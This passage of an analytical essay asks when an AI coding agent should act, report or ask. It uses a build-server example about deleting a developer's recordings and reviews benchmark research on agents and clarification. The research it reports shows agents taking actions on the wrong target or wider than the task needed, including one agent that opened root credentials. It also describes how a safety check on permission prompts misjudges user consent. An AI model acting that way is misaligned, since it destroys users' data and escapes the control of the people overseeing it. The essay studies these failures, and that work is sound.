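At p = 0.8, this is 1 + 0.2(5 + 95m), or 2 + 19m. If she never misses a report, the expected loss is 2, compared with 3 for asking, 8 for leaving the folder alone and 20 for deleting it. But the advantage over asking is small, and it disappears once she fails to read about 5% of such reports in time.

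The limit on m depends heavily on p and on how bad it is to interrupt her. By day, asking has a loss of 3 and is always the best alternative. At night, asking has a loss of 9, and the best alternative is to leave the folder alone in the first two rows below and to delete it in the last.

| Chance she approves (p) | Expected loss | Best by day if m is below | Best at night if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|
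| 0.60 | 3 + 38m | Never | 8% |
| 0.80 | 2 + 19m | 5% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 1.25 + 4.75m | 37% | 79% |

In the daytime case at p = 0.8, acting also loses its advantage if the developer minds even slightly that the agent chose without her. An added loss of just 1 makes asking at least as good, even when she reads every report. At night, the same loss only lowers the limit on m from 32% to 26%.

If she has no view, so that p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the comparison is less clear. With no missed reports, the expected loss is 2 to 5 if the agent moves the recordings and 2 to 8 if it leaves them alone. To limit the worst case, an agent would ask by day and move the recordings at night, provided m was below about 4%.

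So a lot depends on m, and therefore on whether agents write these reports truthfully and people read them. The agent can also reduce the damage from a missed report. If it chose storage that keeps files for a year, the developer would rarely lose the recordings, even if she missed the report.

### The pressure of a finished act

A finished act puts some pressure on the developer to accept it. Once the recordings are in storage and the release is out, leaving them is easier than undoing them, so she may put up with something she would have refused if the agent had asked.

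*Majeed v. Weiss et al*, decided in Colombo in 1921, is an extreme example. A principal telegraphed his agent to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also meant to accept the renewed offer, and he accepted it. The principal repudiated the contract, but the agent still took delivery of some of the goods and shipped them to him. The principal then dealt with the goods and accounted to the seller at the contract price. The court held that the agent's honest reading of the instruction bound the principal. It also held that by dealing with the goods, the principal had ratified the contract, meaning he had approved it after the fact, despite his earlier refusal.

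Silence can also count as approval in law. In the Australian paper case, Griffith held that if the New York company knew of a contract made in its name and didn't object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that it had agreed. Kleinberger describes a garage whose mechanics have given regular customers a 10 percent discount for years. The owner knows and has never objected, so the mechanics have authority to continue.

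An AI agent should be more careful about silence than those courts were. The developer may not have read the report, or she may have read it and decided that complaining wasn't worth the trouble. She has a reason to leave the move in place whenever undoing it would bother her more than the move does. She may therefore be mildly annoyed and say nothing, and an agent that makes twenty such choices a week could cause a good deal of annoyance without hearing about it.

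Defenders of acting and reporting can fairly reply that the alternatives aren't neutral either. The wording of a question can steer her, and if the agent leaves the recordings alone, she still faces an outcome that has already happened, a failed release. The agent can reduce the pressure on her by letting her reverse the action in one step and by not treating silence as permission for next time. The Restatement has a useful standard for the report, although the rule is meant for agents with a conflict of interest. Under that rule, a principal's consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, except those the principal already knew or didn't want to know.

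These measures work best for a developer who already wanted to keep the recordings on the server, because she will recognize the move as a mistake and reverse it. If she had no view, she has to form one after the agent has acted, and she may drift towards accepting what it did. Acting and reporting then gives her a veto, but less choice than she would have had if the agent had asked. A veto is probably enough for one folder of videos on a night when she is asleep. But if the agent moves the recordings every night, it is in effect deciding whether the team keeps them on the server, and it should ask her about that in the morning.

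## Can an agent notice that the request has run out?

So far, the agent on the build server has always noticed that the developer's request didn't settle what to do with the folder of recordings, and it has stopped to weigh its options. A real agent might delete the folder without stopping to consider this, because the folder was big and the job was to free space.

An agent that doesn't notice that a request leaves a limit unsettled can't infer, hold back or report properly. It won't check whether the developer's purpose settles the limit, it won't apply a conservative default that covers only unsettled limits, and it can't report alternatives it never considered. Calculating expected losses doesn't help either, because an agent that wrongly puts the chance that the developer would approve at 99% will delete the folder even though its arithmetic is correct.

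Asking before every action is the only policy that doesn't require the agent to notice that the request has run out. But the developer then has to spot the unsettled choice herself among dozens of routine commands.

### Acting on a guess

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on work much like the developer's. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as clearing a build cache, deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented accident, a known security flaw or the documentation of a tool. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same within a family, while the wording of the instruction varies in three ways:

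- **Clarity of intent** has four levels, from a full statement of the action to a vague one.
- **Certainty of the target** has four levels, from an exact name to a phrase like "the old one" when several things are old.
- **Reach of the damage** has two levels, a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread.

That makes 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Afterwards, a program compares the system with its earlier state to check what the agent changed. An overstep is an action on the wrong object, or one wider in scope than the task needed.

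Ji and colleagues tested three models in three programs: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenCode, which runs models from several companies. Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract describes the first range as shares of all runs, but its body and tables contradict this.

| Program and model | Acted | Overstepped when it acted | Asked |
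|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Haiku in Claude Code asked about 26 times as often as DeepSeek-v4 and acted much less, but when it did act, it overstepped as often as DeepSeek-v4 did. If it had asked only on the tasks where it was going to overstep, it should have overstepped less often when it acted. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that an agent can ask a lot without being good at noticing when it should.

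Vague targets hurt the agents' performance most. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe successes, meaning they did the right thing and nothing more, compared with only 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Yet the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% with the clearest. They typically picked a plausible object from what they could see and went ahead. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% of actions to 29.4%.

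The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted: they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. By the reasoning behind Horvitz's thresholds, an agent should need more certainty as the harm from a mistake grows, but these agents apparently didn't. This test was weaker than the others because the instructions had only two levels of reach, but all five combinations showed little or no response to reach.

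This matters because some mistakes do spread further. The agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks like closing or reassigning an issue, but in 77.2% of runs on a small group of tasks that involved shared infrastructure, such as silencing an alert or raising a capacity limit.

### Vague intent offers no obvious question

The agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but vague intent had a less regular effect. As intent went from clearest to vaguest, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and then 49.6% of runs. It asked less often at the vaguest level than at the one before, although it presumably had more reason to.

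Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has specific options to ask about. If a user says "delete the old branch" and there are four old branches, the agent can list them and ask which one she means. If it can't tell what she wants done at all, it has no options to list, so it guesses or stops without asking. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the vaguer levels of intent also added hints that the system was in live use, so wording may not account for the whole pattern. Still, the explanation is plausible and fits the recordings. The agent can see exactly one large folder, so it knows which folder is in question. But the developer never made a decision about it, and nothing on the disk shows that the decision is missing.

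An agent can get round this by writing the list itself. A developer can answer "Should I delete these, move them or leave them?" even if they have never heard of the recordings. Agents seem to do this quite often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code stopped work during interactive sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%, and getting approval before an action for 11%.

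Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also contain more choices, so an agent could ask twice as many questions without noticing a larger share of the gaps. We can't tell from the data whether this happened, because they don't include the questions Claude should have asked but didn't.

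In 5% of interruptions, the user stepped in to change the requirements partway through. Some may have been deciding what they wanted as they watched the work, as one would expect when a request is indeterminate, while others may just have remembered something.

### The same model in different software

How often an agent asks depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. In UnderspecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode and 31.8% in Codex. In OpenCode, it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run, without asking a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a tool for asking, which makes asking an obvious next step. They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool.

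The paper's own table suggests that giving a model a tool for asking, though it sounds sensible, isn't enough. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in about 32% of all runs in both programs, so the extra questions didn't replace bad guesses. Its safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The two programs may differ in other ways, and a run can't succeed if its question goes unanswered. Still, the tool seems to make it easier for a model to ask when it is already uncertain, and to do less to make it uncertain about the right things.

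### Newer models

UnderspecBench has limits beyond its weak test of damage. The models were small or are no longer recent. Nobody approved the agents' commands, though someone might in a real company. Each task has a single intended action, so an agent may lose credit for a defensible alternative. This also means that every vague instruction has a hidden right answer, as in the clarification benchmarks.

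*AM-Bench* covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six versions in which something is vague or missing. The agents ran every version in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs, and received no answers to any questions they asked.

| What the instruction lacked | Agent asked | Agent finished the task |
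|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 77.0% |
| The goal was missing | 31.8% | 13.8% |
| The limits were ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% |
| The limits were missing | 4.9% | 77.5% |

The newer models asked least about limits, and the last column suggests why. An agent that isn't told its goal soon gets stuck and can easily notice the problem, whereas one that isn't told its limits can carry on to the end. Agents with missing limits finished the task as often as those with complete instructions, but every run they finished broke at least one limit from the complete version. In one set of runs, an agent created a storage area whether or not the instruction stated its limits, but without them it also opened a file of root credentials, which give full control of an account.

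It is a little unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it, though most requests imply that it should stay out of root credentials. Either way, an agent can't wait until it gets stuck to discover an unstated limit. It has to ask whether the next step is permitted, even when nothing prevents it.

The harness mattered in these tests too. When something was vague or missing, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw. So saying that a model asks when it's unsure means little without naming the harness.

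*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing requests that users hadn't thought through. In one example, a checkout keeps timing out and the user tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, so a retry would charge the customer twice, but the user doesn't know this. The benchmark has 64 tasks like it. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project, and the user's first instruction covers at most two.

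Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these instructions than with complete ones. They could submit work up to four times and get feedback on what had gone wrong, but that didn't close the gap. Most of the failures came from poor use of evidence. Agents fixed the case the user had reported but missed the rule behind it, never opened the record that showed what to do, or ignored evidence in their own test output.

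These users resemble the man in Wittgenstein's example who asked for a game without thinking of dice. A shop owner who has never thought about double charges needn't decide whether to allow them, because everything she wants counts against them. Liu and colleagues had reviewers check that the evidence in each project pointed to a single required behaviour, so their benchmark tests whether agents can see what a purpose implies, which they often can't. It doesn't include cases where the purpose leaves the choice open. But an agent that doesn't open the payment log probably won't look inside the folder of recordings either, so it can't tell whether the purpose settles the matter.

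Liu and colleagues also studied 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project. The rest presumably had to come from the users. Some users probably knew what they wanted from the start and others decided along the way, but the study doesn't separate the two.

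### Teaching an agent to separate its doubts

An agent can be unsure because the job is hard or because the request is unclear, and only the second is a reason to ask the user what she wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report the two separately. Before each action, the agent rates how unclear the request is from 0 to 1, explains the rating, and, if the rating is 0.5 or more, asks the user for clarification. It then rates its confidence in the action itself. The method requires only a change to the prompt.

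Matsnev tested it with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from about half of the tasks. One task might leave out the colour of a shirt, and another might say "put a mug somewhere". On the household tasks, the models correctly judged whether to ask 68% of the time on average, compared with 58% when they reported a single confidence rating. On the shopping tasks, the figure rose from 32% to 49%, about what a coin toss would get.

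The paper's main measure is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of an agent's questions that were warranted with the share of unclear tasks that prompted a question. The method's average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. When half the tasks are unclear, an agent that asks every time scores 0.67. So although the method improved on a single rating, these agents were still not good at telling clear requests from unclear ones.

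The extra ratings also lowered success rates. GPT-5.1's rate on a set of ordinary website tasks fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, though the average across all models and tasks fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was clear. Agents were also overconfident. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on every set of tasks, by an average of between 24 and 66 percentage points. An agent that states 97% confidence when it should state 60% would meet the threshold for deleting the recordings in the build server calculation when it shouldn't.

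Training may work better than prompting. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained small models to answer questions about documents, including financial tables. A user might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, gives the model two rewards besides the one for a correct answer. The first teaches it when to ask:

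| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The second teaches it how to ask, by measuring how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the reward is proportional to

log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

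If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user may only repeat the question, and the reward is close to zero. If it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year, which makes the correct answer much more likely.

Before training, when a prompt let the larger model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 32.9% of ambiguous questions and 41.0% of clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. After training, it asked on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. When trained without the first of the two rewards, it asked on only 17.1% of ambiguous questions, and when trained without the second, its answers after asking were less accurate.

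Even so, many of its requests for clarification were probably unnecessary, because only about 16% of the questions in that collection are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be about clear questions. An agent working on a server would have the same problem, because most of its choices are routine and even a modest rate of false alarms could make the few questions that matter hard to spot.

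### Would any of this catch an indeterminate request?

Matsnev's method might notice that the request has run out, though partly by luck. The agent rates the request at every step, so in principle the rating can jump when it finds the recordings, halfway through a job that looked clear at the start. But the agent is prompted to consider whether the user would be happy with any valid option or has "a specific intent they failed to communicate". The developer fits neither description, because she would care about the outcome but has never heard of the recordings and so has no intent to communicate. An agent that took the wording literally could decide that she had no hidden preference and go ahead. It would be easy to add a third possibility to the prompt, that the user would still have to make up her mind, though nobody seems to have tested this.

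CIGAsk's second reward can't be calculated for an indeterminate request, because it requires a correct answer and there isn't one. CIGAsk's simulated user also starts out with the question's intended meaning. The first reward is more promising because it requires only a label for whether the request was settled. Researchers could get these labels by asking real requesters whether they had a view before the question came up. Training with this reward would teach a model when to ask, but not how to help someone decide.

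Another approach is to use a separate checker instead of relying on the agent to notice. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) puts one between the agent and its tools. Before each action, it checks that the tool suits the task, that the details of the action come from the request or from something the agent has found, and that the context supports only one reading, from which the action follows. For example, if a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests and it starts paying them, the checker should stop it, because the user might have wanted to reject them or look at them first.

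On one benchmark, the checker misjudged 2.1% of actions that departed from what the user wanted, compared with 44.3% for a model that only judged whether each action was acceptable. On a second benchmark, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. The checker also intervened in 13.0% of tasks that were going well, compared with 31.2% for the other model.

She and colleagues write as though every user has one true intent, but their third check doesn't depend on that assumption. "Free some space" supports courses other than deleting the recordings, whether or not the developer has a hidden preference. Fang and colleagues' comparison of two plausible answers has the same advantage. But harmless gaps fail the third check too. "Free some space" doesn't determine which temporary file to delete first, so a checker that applied the check strictly would also stop the agent there. To avoid that, it would also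 need to estimate whether the developer would mind.

An agent can learn from such a check that the request has run out, but not whether the developer has an unstated view or no view at all. It may have to ask her to find out. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the first draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what sort of unique tone. The user replies, "Not sure, something different," and works out what is wrong only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. An agent could take a reply like "not sure" as evidence that the person's view is unformed, and stop asking open questions.

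Kim and colleagues trained small models to respond to such users with options and drafts. Their models uncovered around 10% more of what simulated users wanted than the best alternatives did, in conversations about a third shorter. In a study with 75 people, participants were more satisfied and finished sooner. One model without this training got worse when the researchers prompted it to help users discover what they wanted, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

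But these simulated users weren't undecided in the way the developer is either. The researchers took finished stories, articles and drawings, listed their features, and hid the list from both the user and the model. The user recognized a feature only once the model mentioned or produced it. Kim and colleagues say that they modelled how people discover preferences, not how they construct them, and that someone with no initial direction would give the assistant more influence over what she came to want. The model helped the essay's user find a tone that already suited him, whereas the developer could reasonably go either way on the recordings, and the options the agent offers may decide which way she goes.

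## What does a question cost, and how good is the answer?

An agent that notices the gap can ask the developer about it, but the question takes her time and breaks her concentration, and she may have to decide in a hurry. The agent may sit idle until she replies. Frequent questions also annoy people, and some switch them off. Those who leave them on read each question less carefully as the number grows.

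A question stops taking up the user's time once she answers it, but her annoyance and fatigue carry over to the next question, which may matter more. If an agent asks her about ten temporary files at 5 p.m., she is less likely to think properly when it asks about the recordings at 6.

### Broken concentration

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager with a backlog of emails. Each person worked through three batches of twelve emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes with a short question, by phone or instant message.

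People took 22.8 minutes over a batch when left alone and about 20.5 minutes when interrupted, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly shorter emails. Their stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for them.

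Half of the interruptions were about human resources and the rest about other matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for the company party. Both kinds disrupted the work equally. So an agent can't assume that asking a developer about the server is harmless just because the developer is already working on it.

Other studies differ on whom interruptions affect and how. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports that interruptions slowed people down but had no effect on their stress. Interruptions may also disrupt programming more than email, because a programmer has to keep many details in mind. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. It also cites a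 study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a programming assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was always present. The loss from a question seems to depend heavily on what it interrupts, although the expected-loss comparison used the same figure for every daytime question.

People often ask for clarification in ordinary conversation. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages from five continents. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they counted 2,053 requests to clear up something the listener hadn't heard or understood, about one every 1.4 minutes. That is more often than Mark's supervisor interrupted, but people don't usually think of these requests as interruptions. This is probably because the speaker is already paying attention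 to what she has just said, so she doesn't have to leave another task and return to it.

These repairs are also quick, with the request and reply together taking no longer, on average, than the remark they fix. People can say "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong, or "Who?", which points to the missing part, or "She had a boy?", which needs only a "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners in all 12 languages tend to choose the most specific form they can, doing a little more work so that the speaker can do less.

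An agent can do the same by finding out what the recordings are and asking about them by name. But Dingemanse and colleagues studied trouble with hearing and understanding, where the speaker knew what she had meant. "She had a boy?" is a safe guess because the speaker will say no if it was a girl. Someone who hasn't decided what they want can't correct a wrong guess as easily.

### When to ask

Waiting for an answer does not in itself harm the agent, but it may harm the requester. If the developer is in a meeting, the release is delayed until they reply. The agent can reduce such delays by putting several questions in one message. In tests of coding agents, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5-Coder tended to do this, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one question at a time and needed nearly one more round of questions per task. A combined message takes longer to read but interrupts the requester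 only once.

An agent can also ask early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of an answer matters. They used 84 versions of tasks with a detail missing and supplied the true detail when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The agents could not ask for it themselves. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs across four models.

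The reasoning behind the experiment is that an answer can't rescue work already built on a wrong guess. Let C be the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. Then

value of an answer now ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − C).

If 60% of what the agent has done rested on a guess about the goal, learning the real goal is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start. C should rise quickly in this case because a goal affects nearly every step, whereas a missing input, such as which file to use, affects only some.

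The results fit this fairly well. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts, for the task sets where timing made the clearest difference.

| What was missing | No answer | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| An input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| A limit | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

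The first two rows come from short tasks with software tools, and the third comes from repairs to real programs. Each figure is based on 18 to 31 pairings of a model and a task, so small differences mean little. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. That claim is too strong, because an answer about a limit still helped 90% of the way through.

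A late answer about a limit probably helped because an agent can rewrite code that breaks a rule. Asking about an irreversible action, such as deleting a folder, is useful only before the agent takes it, however much of the task remains.

Agents tend to ask later than they should. In a separate test of 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Those models are now at least a generation old, but late questions are to be expected, since an agent often discovers what it doesn't know by doing the work.

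*SWE-Clar* (2026) compared two ways for an agent to build new software from a client's incomplete requirements. In one, the agent read the materials, asked all its questions and then wrote the code. In the other, it could keep asking while it coded. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and 7 succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the figures were 29 and 3. Agents that could keep asking did worse, apparently because they didn't properly work the later answers into code they had already written.

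On the build server, the agent should list the disk's contents before it deletes anything, since listing is quick and changes nothing. If it does this at 5 p.m., it will find the recordings while the developer is still at her desk, and it can ask her one question about everything it is unsure of. An agent that deletes as it goes may not reach the recordings until midnight, when she is unlikely to be there to answer.

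This evidence favours early questions when the requester already knows the answer, because both studies started from requirements that somebody had already settled. A person who still has to decide may answer better later, when there is something to look at. But an early question gives her the afternoon to think, and she can reply that she wants to see a few of the videos first.

### Prompts that nobody reads

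The best data on what happens when an agent interrupts people too often are about permission prompts. For a long time, Claude Code showed one before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default on several of its plans. A separate model examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for the change.

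Claude Code users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that they weren't reading the prompts, because nearly all the commands may have been fine, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone. Still, it suggests that people will engage with a decision of some substance.

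Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Some of these users were delegating sensibly, since a rule that lets the agent run a code formatter saves them from answering the same trivial question again. But users who turn off every prompt also won't be asked before the agent does something serious, such as deleting the only backup.

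Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the check had allowed.

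The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest evidence that each prompt makes the next one less useful. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people working on their own projects may be more careful. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal rate was low even near the start, and a long command in a small box is hard to judge even when one is fresh.

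The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a working database. Of those that used the automatic check, 2.4% did. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm happens across all sessions. Users also chose which mode to use, and those who chose the automatic check may have been doing different work.

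All of these figures come from a company reporting on its own product, in an announcement that the product was becoming the default. The tester study is the most convincing because everyone saw a dangerous command and the right response was to refuse it.

A permission prompt shows the user an action the agent has already chosen, and the expected answer is nearly always yes. With a clarifying question, the agent asks what she wants, and she can't answer "delete, move or keep?" by pressing the approve button. So it would be wrong to conclude that people pay attention to only 13.6% of questions. But prompts and questions appear in the same window and draw on the same attention. A developer who has approved fifty commands since lunch is likely to give a question about the recordings less thought than it needs.

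This is a reason to let an automatic check handle routine actions, so that the few questions left stand out. But the check can also misjudge what a user has allowed. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't mentioned overwriting the project's history.

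To prevent this, the check's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, "free some space" doesn't authorize deleting the recordings. The check should block the deletion, and the agent would then look for another way or ask. The check can stop an agent from acting without a decision, but the developer still has to make it.

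### Fewer questions, and better ones

Someone who wants fewer interruptions could simply limit them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this with eight models on customer service and shopping tasks, using simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. To measure the burden on the user, they gave each question a cost:

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability.

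A model scores reading effort and avoidability, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, if the agent could look up the answer, or if the task doesn't depend on it. A perfectly clear question that the agent could have answered almost entirely by itself might cost 1 + 0 + 0.9, or 1.9.

Limits of one, two and three questions per task cut the total cost by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with no limit, but they could earn much of that reward without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the extra reward that came from asking. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, with no fixed limit, cut the cost by only 16%.

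Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The annotators usually found the conversation whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring. The number of questions wasn't the main source of fatigue, and their length hardly mattered. This is weak evidence, since only two people took part and they were reading other people's conversations, but it is encouraging for an agent with something complicated to explain. One long question about the recordings may bother the developer less than three short ones about things the agent could have checked.

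Models differ widely in how well they use their questions. On telephone and internet support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points of reward from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before sending it. This lowered the cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. But on the shopping tasks, the agents sometimes dropped a question they should have asked, because they treated the options on a product page as choices the shopper had already made. An agent on the build server could make the same mistake with the folder's name or the storage settings.

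A question can also fail because the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with shortened software problem reports and a simulated user who held the full ones, much as in Ambig-SWE. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. They compared the answerable questions with the others and found four differences:

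| Answerable questions | Example | Unanswerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" (the record of where a program failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for the smallest useful piece | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
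| Ask for something the user can do or see | Run a test and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before a separate agent started on the code. They rewarded it for questions that were specific, weren't redundant, had an answer in the full report and concerned the kinds of information that had mattered most in earlier tests. The agent solved 22.4% of the problems with no questions and 41.6% with the full report. It solved 36.8% with CLARITI's questions, which averaged 3.0 per problem, and 35.6% with GPT-5's, which averaged 5.1.

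Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerability, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than when the agent asked nothing. They think useless questions and replies clutter the information the agent works from.

Like the other clarification tests, this one assumes that the answer exists before the question is asked. Its definition makes "Do you want to keep these recordings?" unanswerable for a developer who has never heard of them, though she can answer it by deciding. CLARITI's examples do show how to make deciding easier. The agent should give her one or two videos to open and a choice of specific actions, instead of asking for her general policy on test data.

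Even good questions can lead people to check an assistant's answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These participants found the questions relevant and useful, and few thought answering them took much effort. But they spent less time than the other participants reviewing the assistant's recommendation (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more faulty recommendations unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

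Each faulty recommendation broke a requirement the person could see. For instance, someone who needs a lock within a week might tell the assistant they would rather install it themselves, and the assistant might recommend one they can install but that takes two weeks to arrive. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that answering had settled the matter, or the recommendation may have seemed right because it followed their stated preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

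So a developer who chooses to move the recordings might not check where the agent moved them. The agent shouldn't treat her answer as approval of everything connected with the move.

### Answers made on the spot

Suppose the agent asks at a good moment and the developer reads the question carefully. If she had no view beforehand, she forms her answer on the spot, and the question partly shapes it.

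Slovic argues that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it. He illustrates this with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic argues that the research on preferences fits the third umpire best.

The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in several studies, one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like these:

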